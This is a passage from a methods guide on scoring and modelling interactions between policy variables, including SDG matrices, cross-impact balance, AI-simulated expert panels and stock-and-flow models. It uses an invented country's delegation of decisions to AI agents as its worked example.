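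Weitz and colleagues did not consider row sums sufficient for setting priorities. Three of the four targets with the highest row sums, for example, strongly help or at least support climate policy, and climate policy makes progress harder on six other targets, including affordable housing and social protection. A government that looked only at direct effects would miss this. They therefore added a term for two-step effects:

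Total influence of *i* = *Dᵢ* + ½ × Σ (*sᵢⱼ* × *Dⱼ*)

Here *Dᵢ* and *Dⱼ* are the row sums of variables *i* and *j*, and *sᵢⱼ* is the score for the effect of *i* on *j*. The assessor multiplies each *sᵢⱼ* by *Dⱼ*, adds up the products and halves the total, on the assumption that influence weakens with distance. The table shows some of the results, counting one place for each tied target.

| Target | Row sum | Place | Total influence | Place |
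|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective institutions | 51 | 1 | 567 | 1 |
| Sustainable consumption and production | 43 | 2 | 513 | 2 |
| Resource efficiency | 40 | 3 | 509 | 3 |
| Waste | 29 | 6 (tied) | 381 | 4 |
| Women's participation | 31 | 4 | 362.5 | 7 |
| Energy efficiency | 20 | 17 | 322 | 10 |
| Social protection | 25 | 12 | 249.5 | 17 |
| Exports from developing countries | −9 | 34 | −127.5 | 34 |

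The top three and bottom three targets stayed where they were, and most of the changes were in the middle. Weitz and colleagues describe a larger fall for social protection, from 9th to 17th, but part of it comes from how they numbered ties. Three targets shared 6th place in their direct ranking, and the next one was numbered 7th instead of 9th.

For effective institutions, the indirect term accounts for 516 of the 567 points, or 91%. This is mostly because each target has 33 direct links but 33 × 33 = 1,089 two-step paths, and the product of two scores can reach 9, while no direct score exceeds 3. So the ranking by total influence is almost entirely a ranking by indirect influence, even though the indirect term is halved.

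The weight of ½ is a convention. Adem and colleagues used the same formula for Somalia without it, and the total for the goal on peace, justice and strong institutions went from 35 to 963. *A stakeholder group assessment of interactions* also left it out for Cambodia, where the total for the same goal went from 34 to 729. Totals from different studies are therefore not comparable. Within the Swedish study, the choice of weight hardly matters for the ranking because the indirect term dominates either way. With a weight of 1, the first ten targets would keep the same order.

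Weitz and colleagues acknowledge that their case for including second-order effects is so far only mathematical. To show that the new ranking leads to better decisions, someone would have to compare what happened under one set of priorities with what would have happened under another.

### Delegation's effect on oversight

In the invented country, AI delegation helps oversight directly (+1), but the indirect paths all point the other way.

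| Path from delegation to oversight | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through competition | −1 × +1 | −1 |
| Through skill | −2 × +2 | −4 |
| Through bargaining power | −2 × +1 | −2 |
| **All two-step paths** | | **−7** |

Half of −7 is −3.5, so the total effect is 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. Auditors can search every decision, but fewer people in the country can recognize a bad one, and on these scores the loss outweighs the gain. The result depends on *w*, the weight on two-step paths. The total is 1 − 7*w*, which is negative when *w* exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14.

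The same calculation changes delegation's effect on competition from −1 to −0.5, on skill from −2 to −2.5 and on bargaining power from −2 to −4.5. With the −2.5 for oversight, the new scores add up to −10, but the Swedish formula gives −8.5 for delegation's overall influence, compared with a row sum of −4.

The difference of 1.5 comes from paths that return to delegation. More delegation lowers skill and bargaining power, and because both normally slow delegation, it rises further. The formula adds this rise to the total as if it made up for some of the damage to the other variables. The problem is small with 34 targets, where only 33 of the 1,089 paths return to their starting point, but larger with five variables, where 4 of the 16 do. An assessor who wants to know what delegation does to the rest of the country should leave those paths out and report −10.

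Another advantage of leaving out the three disputed scores in the delegation column is that the result doesn't depend on their signs. If all three were +1 instead of −1, the result that includes them would change from −8.5 to −11.5, while the result without them would stay at −10.

The ranking of the other four variables is less stable. Competition has the second-highest row sum, but it drops to last of the four when two-step paths are included.

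| Variable | Row sum | Total influence | Total if the three disputed scores are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Oversight | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Bargaining power | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Competition | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Skill ranks first in every column, so the case for protecting it does not depend on the disputed scores. The table is not a sound basis for choosing among the other three.

### Longer chains

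The two-step limit is arbitrary, and the Stockholm Environment Institute says its researchers are still considering how deep into the network it is useful to go. The obvious extension is to add longer chains and halve the weight at each extra step. For delegation's effect on oversight, chains of one to six steps then contribute +1, −3.5, −0.75, −5, −8.25 and −12.5. Distant effects grow in this matrix despite the halving, because each extra step eventually multiplies the effects by about 3.6 before weighting. The total converges only if the weight per step is below about 0.28.

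The mathematician Jonathan Dawes takes a different approach, which ignores the size of the total and looks at proportions. Dawes (2022), in *SDG interlinkage networks*, uses a very simple model in which each variable changes at a rate equal to the sum of the others' current levels, each multiplied by its score. After a while, one pattern usually outgrows all the rest. Every variable then grows or shrinks at the same rate, so their proportions stay fixed. These proportions satisfy

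λ × *vⱼ* = Σ *sᵢⱼ* × *vᵢ*

where *vⱼ* is variable *j*'s part in the pattern and λ is the growth rate. Mathematicians call the proportions the leading eigenvector and the growth rate the leading eigenvalue. Dawes calls the pattern the dominant mode of response.

*System-level consequences of synergies and trade-offs between SDGs* (Dawes, Zhou and Moinuddin, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two variables raise each other, and both raise a third, with every score equal to 1. The three variables gain in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, because two variables raise the third and only one raises each of the others.

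Network researchers often use these proportions as a measure of centrality, or how important each member of a network is. The simplest measure, degree centrality, is the row or column sum of a scored matrix. Eigenvector centrality, which uses these proportions, also accounts for how well connected a variable's neighbors are, and their neighbors in turn. The word "importance" is confusing here because the calculation measures the support a variable receives, not its influence. In the example, the third variable scores highest although it influences nothing. An assessor who wants to measure influence has to swap the rows and columns first.

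Negative scores are also a problem because it is unclear what negative importance would mean. Dawes and colleagues therefore interpret the numbers as rates of progress, so a negative number means that a variable moves backwards.

In the invented country's dominant pattern, delegation moves in the opposite direction to the other four variables. If the initial push is a rise in delegation, then for every point delegation rises, competition falls by about 0.5, skill by 1.2, bargaining power by 1.4 and oversight by 0.9. Unlike row sums, this pattern does not depend on how the assessor words the variables. Renaming delegation "human approval" would change only the sign of its own number.

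The pattern is still only a tendency in the scores. The model's values have no upper limit, so it would eventually show agents making more than 100% of decisions. Dawes defends it as the simplest possible model, which is fair as long as nobody treats it as a forecast.

### Finding the links that matter most

Dawes also calculates how much a slight change in one score would speed up overall progress or make it more equal across the goals. For the SDGs, stronger links from progress on poverty, hunger and health to goals that currently get little help from it, such as responsible consumption, would generally do both.

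In the invented country, faster growth could mean a faster loss of skill and oversight, so it is not a sensible aim, but the calculation is still useful for finding weak points. The growth rate is most sensitive to the score of +1 for bargaining power's effect on skill. Raising that score by a tenth of a point would raise the rate by about 1%. None of the experts' main disputes concerned this score, so it is worth going back to check. The result also suggests that the government could slow the decline by paying for training, which would make skill depend less on workers' bargaining power.

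A third calculation looks for a hierarchy by giving each variable a height so that, as far as possible, every link points one level up. Variables at the bottom are "upstream" and mostly influence others, while those at the top are mostly influenced by others. A measure of disorder runs from 0, when every link points exactly one level up, to 1, when there is no hierarchy.

In the invented country, delegation is furthest upstream, followed by skill, and oversight is furthest downstream. But the disorder is about 0.92, and influence runs in both directions between most of the variables, so this order is very weak evidence of what causes what. The method also treats negative links as positive, so an upstream variable may have harmful effects.

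### What three SDG matrices had in common

Dawes applied these methods to three matrices from different groups. One came from a 2015 expert review by the International Council for Science, another from the 177 sources behind a 2019 United Nations report, and the third from a survey of 50 experts. In all three, one pattern clearly outgrew the others. Poverty, hunger and health were among the goals that gained most, while life below water and life on land were among those that gained least. In the 2015 matrix, life below water went backwards.

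This agreement is encouraging, but the three matrices are not fully independent, because the survey's organizers had invited the people who wrote the other two reports to take part. The matrices also reflect what people have studied. Energy is far upstream in the survey matrix but only in the middle of the other two, probably because the survey was about computer models that economists and climate scientists originally built around energy and climate. Gender equality is an important driver in the expert review but much less so in the matrix based on published sources. Those sources contain little about it, which Dawes suspects is a gap in the research.

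An AI matrix could easily have the same flaw, since researchers have studied AI's effect on jobs far more than, say, its effect on how courts work. Blank cells should therefore not be filled in with 0. Dawes, Zhou and Moinuddin had no data for many links between SDG targets in Indonesia and Bangladesh and had to leave them out, and about half of the 169 targets then had a value of exactly zero. Those zeros show where information is missing and don't indicate how much progress to expect.

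The best idea in Dawes's comparison is a test for conflicting evidence. In the sources behind the United Nations report, there were 123 statements that energy helps water and 61 that it harms water. Averaging them would give a mild positive link. Dawes instead built 100,000 versions of the matrix and drew the sign of each link at random, with odds matching the split in the statements, so energy helped water in about two-thirds of the versions. The goals on water, life below water and life on land got worse in a substantial share of the versions, although all three made progress in the averaged matrix. Some of the results fell into two or three separate clusters, because the whole pattern changed when a few heavily weighted links changed sign.

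Someone assessing AI could do the same when a panel of experts disagrees. If five of seven experts scored a link −2 and two scored it +1, the computer would use −2 in five-sevenths of the versions. This method also works when there are too many disputed scores to try every combination.

### Testing the arithmetic

All these methods multiply scores, which is not strictly valid for an ordinal scale. The path through skill is −4 only if a moderate effect is twice as strong as a slight one. If it were 1.5 times as strong, delegation's total effect on oversight would be about −1.4, and if it were three times as strong, −5.5. The total effect is negative in both cases, but its size depends on the ratio assumed.

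The units also affect what a weight of ½ means. Suppose the assessor divides every score by 3, so that the strongest possible link passes on a change in full and no path can be stronger than any of its links. The direct effect becomes 1/3 and the two-step paths add up to −7/9. With the same weight of ½, the total is −1/18, or about −0.17 on the original scale. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the calculated harm of delegation to oversight is moderate or close to zero.

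Double counting is harder to detect because it happens before the calculation. If an expert scored delegation's direct effect on oversight as −1 because auditors lose skill, the total would be −4.5 instead of −2.5. No formula can correct this, so the assessor has to read the written reason for each score and check whether it mentions another variable in the matrix.

Rankings are the least reliable result of these calculations. Assubayeva and Marco (2024), in *Methodological approaches on synergies and trade-offs within the 2030 Agenda*, conclude that there is no definitive way to rank goals by their effects in a network. They warn that eigenvector centrality can give arbitrary results when a network has both positive and negative links. They recommend positive-negative centrality, which is designed for both kinds of link and gives each goal one score for how much it affects others and another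 for how much others affect it. Few studies have used it so far.

*Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* (2026) shows how fragile a ranking can be, though its ranking uses statistics from 114 countries instead of expert scores. The goal on sustainable cities had five outgoing links and three incoming ones, which suggests that it drives progress, but its net influence weighted by link strength was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.20. The intervals for most of the other goals also included zero, and the order of the goals changed with the choice of centrality measure.

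These problems suggest checks that take a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The table applies them to the effect of delegation on oversight, with one change at a time.

| Check | Total effect on oversight |
|---|---|
| Swedish formula, weight ½ | −2.5 |
| Direct effect only | +1 |
| Weight ¼ | −0.75 |
| Weight 1 | −6 |
| All scores divided by 3, result converted back | −0.17 |
| Delegation raises competition (+1 instead of −1) | −1.5 |
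| Delegation lowers bargaining power only slightly (−1 instead of −2) | −2 |
| Delegation lowers skill only slightly (−1 instead of −2) | −1.5 |
| Direct effect is the strongest possible (+3) | −0.5 |

No single change of score in the table makes the total positive, but several changes at once might. If each of the seven scores in the calculation could be one point lower, unchanged or one point higher, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With a weight of ½, the total is negative in 1,944 of them (89%), zero in 112 and positive in 131. With a weight of ¼, it is negative in 68%. The combinations are not equally likely, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they show that the weight matters at least as much as the usual disagreements between experts.

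An assessor could therefore tell the government that delegation may well weaken oversight once indirect effects are included, mainly because it reduces skill. Reporting "−2.5" would suggest a precision the scores do not have. The most useful next step would be to find out whether auditors catch fewer errors when the workforce around them is less skilled, since that link accounts for more than half of the indirect effect.

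## Finding which combinations of effects can persist

The calculations so far trace how a change in one variable spreads to the others, but not where the changes would stop. In the invented country, oversight might weaken for a year and then recover, or it might stay weak because too few people have the skill to rebuild it. A government considering dropping its approval rule needs to know which is more plausible. Cross-impact balance is a method for finding combinations of changes in which no part pushes another to change.

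### The difficulty with probabilities

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the first cross-impact method in 1966, as a game called Future that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark an anniversary. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to repeat this process many times and count how often each event occurred (Gordon, 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*).

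The experts had to supply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event if another happens, and these must be consistent with their other estimates. Suppose an expert estimates a 50% chance that oversight will be weak in ten years and a 60% chance that skill will be lost. In 100 imagined futures, oversight is weak in 50 and skill is lost in 60, so both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The chance of weak oversight if skill is lost must therefore be between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% and 83%. A plausible answer such as 90% would be inconsistent with the first two estimates.

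An expert's estimates can pass a check of every pair and still be inconsistent as a set. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance. Any two of them could exclude each other, so an expert could enter a conditional probability of 0 for every pair without breaking a limit. But all three cannot exclude one another, because their chances would add up to 150%. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that it is hard to tell which of the many answers is wrong when this happens.

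Gordon thought such contradictions were useful because experts learn from resolving them. But 40 events require 1,560 conditional probabilities, and Gordon admitted that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Nobody had shown that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones, either. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, write that any expert would find it difficult to give fully consistent estimates. Their method tolerates some inconsistency, and they used it to study how 3D printing could affect the Finnish Defence Forces. Other researchers stopped using probabilities.

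### How cross-impact balance works

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, took the second approach when he developed cross-impact balance in 2001. The assessor gives each variable a few possible states, such as "skill kept" and "skill lost". Experts then score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on the same −3 to +3 scale as before.

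To test a combination, the assessor picks one state for each variable and adds up the scores that every state receives from the states picked for the other variables. The combination is consistent if each picked state has the highest sum among the states of its variable, with ties allowed. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the condition as

Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) ≥ Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*)

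for every variable *j* and each of its states *l*. Here *zᵢ* is the state picked for variable *i*, *Cᵢⱼ* is the score of a state of *i* for a state of *j*, and both sums run over all variables *i*.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the test with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement, and Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so the test captures indirect effects without multiplying scores along a path.

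### Three variables in the invented country

Suppose the government looks at three of its five variables and gives each two states. Delegation is limited if agents decide about 20% of routine cases and wide if they decide about 50%. Skill is kept or lost, and oversight is strong or weak. The scores are illustrative.

| State | Limited delegation | Skill kept | Strong oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
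| **Limited delegation** | – | +1 | 0 |
| **Wide delegation** | – | −2 | +1 |
| **Skill kept** | +1 | – | +2 |
| **Skill lost** | −2 | – | −2 |
| **Strong oversight** | +1 | +1 | – |
| **Weak oversight** | −1 | 0 | – |

Opposite states get opposite signs, so wide delegation scores −2 for "skill kept" and +2 for "skill lost".

These scores hold more information than the earlier matrix, which had a single number for skill's effect on delegation. Here, lost skill promotes wide delegation with a strength of 2, while kept skill limits it with a strength of only 1. The strengths differ because an office where nobody can do the work has little choice but to use agents, whereas a capable office may still find them convenient.

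The government probably hopes for the combination of wide delegation, skill kept and strong oversight. In this combination, "limited delegation" gets +1 from kept skill and +1 from strong oversight, totaling +2, so "wide delegation" gets −2 and fails the test. "Skill kept" gets −2 from wide delegation and +1 from strong oversight, totaling −1, so it fails too. The table gives the sums for all eight combinations. A positive sum favors the state named at the top of the column, a negative sum favors its opposite, and 0 is a tie.

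| Combination | Limited | Kept | Strong | States that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited, kept, strong** | +2 | +2 | +2 | None |
| Limited, kept, weak | 0 | +1 | +2 | Weak |
| Limited, lost, strong | −1 | +2 | −2 | All three |
| Limited, lost, weak | −3 | +1 | −2 | Limited, lost |
| Wide, kept, strong | +2 | −1 | +3 | Wide, kept |
| Wide, kept, weak | 0 | −2 | +3 | Kept, weak |
| Wide, lost, strong | −1 | −1 | −1 | Strong |
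| **Wide, lost, weak** | −3 | −2 | −1 | None |

Only two combinations are consistent. In the first, use of agents is limited, skills are kept and oversight is strong, because people still do enough of the work to stay good at it and can supervise the agents. In the second, use is wide, skills are lost and oversight is weak. Agents decide half the cases, and the country lacks the skill and oversight to take those decisions back. Based on these scores, the government cannot expect to keep the combination it hopes for.

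The result depends less on the choice of scale than the totals in the previous step did. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which combinations are consistent, because the test only compares sums. The same two combinations also pass whether a moderate effect is scored as 1.5, 2 or 3 times as strong as a slight one.

### Where the country ends up

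A country can start in an inconsistent combination. To see where it might go, the assessor replaces failing states with ones that have higher sums, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes. Weimer-Jehle calls this succession and describes several rules for it, such as changing all the failing states at once, or ranking the variables from fastest to slowest and changing only the first failing one at each step.

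Suppose the invented country starts with wide delegation, skill kept and strong oversight, which is roughly its position soon after dropping the approval rule, while its experienced caseworkers are still there. The table compares the two rules. Under both, any tied state stays unchanged.

| Step | All at once | Delegation first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Wide, kept, strong | Wide, kept, strong |
| 1 | Limited, lost, strong | **Limited, kept, strong** |
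| 2 | Wide, kept, weak | |
| 3 | Wide, lost, strong | |
| 4 | **Wide, lost, weak** | |

If delegation changes first, offices cut back their use of agents before anyone's skill has faded, and the country settles after one step. If everything changes at once, skill fades while offices are cutting back. The loss of skill then leads them to use agents more again, and the country ends up dependent on them. The experts' scores are the same in both columns, so the difference in outcome comes from the update rule.

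How the assessor resolves ties also matters. At step 2 in the middle column, the sum for limited delegation is 0, which is a tie. If the assessor resolved it in favor of limited delegation, the country would return to limited/lost/strong and alternate between two combinations forever.

An assessor therefore has to justify the rule with evidence from outside the matrix. A ministry can cancel a contract long before skill fades, which supports letting delegation change first. But the government might not act that quickly. If parliament needed eight years to agree on new limits, skill would change first, and the country would end in wide/lost/weak. So the outcome depends on whether the government would limit delegation before skill faded. Succession gives only the order of changes, and estimating how many years they take requires a model with real time steps.

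The same scores suggest that the country could recover from wide/lost/weak if the government brought back its approval rule and kept it until skill returned. The rule would limit delegation, which would let skill return, and skill would then restore oversight. If the government dropped the rule at that point, the country would stay in limited/kept/strong. If it dropped the rule before skill had returned, delegation would spread again at once, because limited delegation would have a sum of −3.

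Six of the eight starting combinations end in wide/lost/weak when all variables change at once. Five do when delegation changes first, then skill, then oversight, and four do when skill changes first. These counts are not probabilities, because real countries do not start from a combination picked at random.

### When few combinations pass, or none

The result depends partly on whether skill and oversight increase or reduce delegation, which is disputed. If the assessor reverses only the scores for oversight's effect on delegation, both combinations remain consistent. Reversing only the scores for skill's effect leaves one consistent combination, limited delegation with kept skill and strong oversight, and it passes on a tie. If the assessor reverses both sets of scores, no combination is consistent.

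Salo and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in the method. They construct small matrices that have no consistent combination, including one whose scores rise and fall in a perfectly orderly way. They also note that only three of 324 combinations passed in a published example by Weimer-Jehle, which they consider too few to represent the range of possible futures.

Finding no consistent combination can still be informative, because Weimer-Jehle proves that succession always ends either in a consistent combination or in a repeating cycle. With both sets of scores reversed and delegation changing first, the invented country cycles through four combinations, all with strong oversight. Skilled staff make agents useful, so offices use more of them and staff lose their skills. Offices that can no longer instruct their agents properly then use them less, and people relearn the work. This cycle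 is plausible, and an assessor who reported only that no combination was stable would miss it.

Salo and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an analyst who studies only the consistent combinations ignores the danger in the others, while someone assessing risk usually wants an estimate that errs on the side of caution. In the invented country, wide/lost/strong fails the test, but the country could spend several years in it, and claimants would live with the results. Failing means that a combination is unlikely to last, given these scores, not that it is unlikely to happen. Salo and colleagues accept the method where the main purpose is for an organization to learn, but not as the basis for decisions about something like a nuclear waste store. Deciding whether to drop the approval rule falls somewhere between these two uses. The assessor should at least examine the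 most harmful combinations, whether or not they pass.

The method does not show how likely a consistent combination is, though some users present its results as if it did. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, uses it to model how global crises interact. The institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) covers 11 global systems with three to five states each and presents the results as the world's most likely future states. Its explanation for general readers, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, is more careful and describes the method as a way to identify possible stable futures.

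### A panel of simulated experts

Researchers may want help with scoring because the work grows quickly once variables have several states. Eleven systems make 110 ordered pairs, and with three to five states per system, each pair needs 9 to 25 scores. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), the latest version of the institute's model, lists four people who contributed judgments and descriptions of the systems.

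Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for the whole task of working out which futures were plausible for Germany's energy system up to 2050. The model played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. They told it to have the experts argue, note dissent and avoid converging too quickly, but to finish with one agreed answer on each item.

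The simulated panel chose 15 variables, such as public acceptance and the pace of grid construction, and gave each three states. That makes 210 ordered pairs with nine scores per pair, or 1,890 scores in total. Each score has a confidence level from 1 to 5. Pairwise scores cannot express effects that involve three variables at once, so the panel also added a rule that fast permits help the grid more when public acceptance is high.

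Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps. In each one, they drew every score at random around the panel's figure, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest, and widened the spread for later years. They also added random structural shocks, which altered the scores, and random dynamic shocks, which temporarily altered the sums. A dynamic shock could let a state win even though the scores slightly favored another. The share of pathways in line with net-zero emissions grew toward 2050.

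The model then simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, labor and environmental groups, who compared four pathways and picked one. In that pathway, climate policy stays at a medium level until 2040 and tightens in 2045. The tightening came from a random draw, because the panel had decided that policy should change between periods according to set probabilities. A reader who saw only the finished story could easily mistake the tightening for a consequence of the experts' reasoning.

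The procedure takes days instead of months. Its transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words, record the reasoning behind every score, and few human workshops produce such a record. Ross and Ross suggest that the procedure could help regions that cannot afford expert panels.

### Whether the voices count as independent experts

Several experts are better than one mainly because their mistakes partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on how similar the mistakes are. If *n* equally good experts make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the average of their scores is as reliable as that of

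*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent experts. Five experts with unrelated errors count as five. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as about 2.8, and with 0.8 as about 1.2. These correlations are only examples, and nobody has measured the figure for the simulated panel. But its five voices come from the same model with the same training, and each "expert" responds to text that the model has just written for the others. The correlation is probably high.

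Human experts are not independent either, since they read the same reports and defer to the same senior colleagues. But a grid engineer and a union official have different work experience, and either may know something that nobody has written down. Giving a model different roles changes which arguments it produces but adds no new information, which may be why Fröhling and colleagues' simulated participants all had the same blind spot.

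The random draws do not solve this problem. They treat each score's error as independent, so a bias shared across the scores remains in all 10,000 runs. The German matrix may have such a bias. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, found that it has one dominant stable combination, with net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. Ross then ran 500 pathways, redrawing the scores in every period with a spread that had grown sixfold by 2050. Only 14 (2.8%) ended with high emissions. Germany may be that likely to avoid high emissions, or the model's scores may reflect the optimism of the policy documents it was trained on. The simulations cannot show which explanation is right, and Ross does not present the 2.8% as a real-world probability.

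An assessor should therefore count the panel as one well-read expert who keeps thorough notes. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could each play one expert, which would help somewhat, although models trained on similar text may share many errors. A better check is to have people score a random sample of the pairs without seeing the model's answers. For the invented country, scoring 30 pairs of states would take an hour at two minutes each. If the people disagreed with the model mostly in one direction, the assessor would have found a bias that random variation could not reveal.

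### Sudden breaks

Cross-impact balance is weakest when the rules of the system change. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their shocks are disturbances around the panel's scores and that the method does not explicitly model a break into a different regime. They think modeling such a break would require fundamental extensions to the method.

Ross's later paper partly addresses this. It makes 2030 much more turbulent than the other periods and stops the updating in each period after seven changes, so a pathway can end a period between stable combinations. In those runs, pathways were unsettled in 43% of periods on average. Ross also repeats the analysis with alternative matrices that stand for different "worlds". These are rescaled copies of the original scores, so they can strengthen or weaken a known influence but cannot add one that the panel left out. Ross calls the result of adding time steps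 to such a matrix "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against using it as a policy-grade forecast.

In the invented country, better AI could cause a break. Suppose new systems could reliably check the agents' decisions without skilled people. Skill would then no longer affect oversight, so its scores of +2 and −2 would become 0. Wide/lost/strong would replace wide/lost/weak as a consistent combination. The government would keep its oversight but still lose the skill, and would depend on AI for both the decisions and the checks. Random shocks around the old scores would not represent this change properly, because it is permanent and affects particular links for a known reason.

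The assessor can prepare for such breaks by asking the experts which events would make them discard their scores, then having them write a separate matrix for each event. For the government's decision, it is worth writing one for AI that can audit other AI and one for the sudden loss of the main supplier. The loss of the supplier also requires a new state, because "limited" and "wide" both assume that the agents are still running.

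## Adding time, delays and feedback loops

Cross-impact balance gives only the order of changes. To estimate how many years the invented country has to limit delegation before skills fade, an assessor needs a model that includes time. A table of scores leaves out several things that affect timing. Some variables are amounts that build up or drain away, such as the number of people who can check a welfare decision. Some effects arrive late, for example because training a person takes years. Others have a threshold, so losing auditors may do little harm until too few remain to cover every office. An effect can also change in strength or even sign, as in Assubayeva and Marco's example of a hydropower dam that at first supplies water for irrigation but later disrupts the river's fisheries.

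### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram connects variables with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first variable raises the second, and a minus sign means that a rise in the first lowers the second. If the signs around a loop multiply to a plus, the loop is reinforcing and amplifies change. If they multiply to a minus, it is balancing and counteracts change. In the invented country, delegation lowers skill, and skill slows delegation. This loop has two minuses, so it is reinforcing. Delegation also raises oversight, which slows delegation. That loop has one minus, so it is balancing. Modelers mark a delay with two short strokes across the arrow.

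A group that already has a table of scores can draw the diagram in an afternoon, and doing so is nearly always worth the time. The diagram makes it easy to notice when a list of loops is one-sided, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, where the loops are mostly reinforcing.

A diagram of feedback loops cannot show which loop will dominate. *Societal Change in the Age of AI*, a system-dynamics study based on published research and six expert consultations, describes loops in which rising costs, distrust and security risks offset the early gains from AI. It concludes that sharing the benefits more widely would stabilize adoption. This is plausible, but the study has not yet quantified the loops, and the same diagram is also consistent with gains that outweigh these problems.

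### Drafting the diagram with a language model

Drawing a large diagram by hand is slow, and experts forget links outside their own field. Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, describe a 2026 method that combines experts with a language model. They applied it to population change, but the steps would work for AI:

1. The team writes a short account of the problem.
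2. Experts draw a diagram, in this case over three sessions and a workshop.
3. A language model, here GPT-4o, draws its own diagram from the same account.
4. The team merges the two.
5. The language model compares the merged diagram with a collection of published sources and cites a passage for every change it recommends.
6. A panel of specialists reviews the result.

The language model added loops about education and urbanization, though its first draft had ambiguous variables and some loops that did not close. Specialists in system dynamics found that the diagram, which experts and the model had built together, was missing an important delay. Births affect the number of potential parents only about two decades later, so the diagram needed separate age groups.

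The panel validated the diagram by judging its loops clear, plausible and useful for policy. Izadbakhsh and colleagues do not report the panel's size or any numerical test of the diagram. The panel's judgment is weak evidence, because a panel can easily fail to notice a missing link if its members would have left it out too.

The automated tests in *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) give a better idea of what language models can do here. They covered several models, most of them recent at the time. The models passed 83% to 100% of the tests that asked them to turn simple sentences into a diagram. These sentences used nonsense nouns, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. But no model passed more than one of the three tests that required it to include the links experts consider essential in a real system. Three tests are very few, and newer models may do better. For now,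 it makes sense to give a language model the experts' written reasons for their scores and have it turn them into a diagram, instead of asking it what causes what.

### Running the scores forward

A fuzzy cognitive map puts a weight on each arrow, usually between −1 and +1, and recalculates every variable step by step:

*xⱼ*(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σ *wᵢⱼ* × *xᵢ*(*t*))

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is the level of variable *i* at step *t*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of its effect on variable *j*. The function *f* keeps the result within limits. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which turns any number into one between −1 and +1. Some versions also add the variable's own previous level inside the brackets.

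The weights used in the table are the illustrative scores for delegation, skill and oversight, each divided by 3. Zero is today's level, and delegation stays at +1 throughout.

| Step | Skill | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +0.32 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| Final level | −0.60 | −0.06 |

Oversight improves at first, but the improvement disappears as skill falls. A minister who evaluated the policy after one step would see only the improvement and call the policy a success.

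Once the scores exist, the map takes about an hour in a spreadsheet and is worth doing to see whether an effect might reverse. It is a poor guide to the size of an effect because the results depend on how the scores are scaled. If the assessor had not divided them by 3, oversight would have ended at −0.75 instead of −0.06. The map is also a poor guide to dates, since a step doesn't correspond to a month or a year.

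### Stocks, flows and the missing experts

A stock-and-flow model uses real quantities and dates. A stock is an amount that builds up, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. System dynamics is the field of building such models, usually with feedback loops between the stocks.

Suppose the invented country has 100 experts who can check the agents' decisions. Each year 5% of them leave and 5 new ones qualify, so the number is steady. Then AI use cuts the number of new experts from 5 to 1 a year. Training takes five years, so employers must have reduced their intake five years before the number of experts starts to fall. Counting from that point, the number after *t* years is

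20 + 80 × 0.95ᵗ

After ten years, about 68 experts remain. If oversight needs 60, restoring full recruitment in year 10 is too late to prevent a shortage, even though the government might think it has acted in time. The new trainees need five years to qualify, and until then only one expert a year joins. The number of experts falls below 60 in year 14 and reaches about 57 in year 15.

| Full recruitment resumes | Experts at that point | Lowest number | Years that end below 60 |
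|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 73 | 61 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 68 | 57 | 3 |
| Year 14 | 59 | 50 | 10 |

The government would therefore have to act while it still had about 73 experts, 13 more than it needs. An assessor could not have worked this out from a score of −2 for delegation's effect on skill.

The shortage would also make it harder to switch the agents off. Doing so in year 15 would leave 57 people to do work that once occupied 100, about 75% more for each. If lack of practice had slowed them to 80% of their old speed, each person's share would take more than twice as long as it used to.

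A model of this kind is worth building if a decision depends on when something will happen and somebody can count the stock. This one needs only a few numbers and a spreadsheet.

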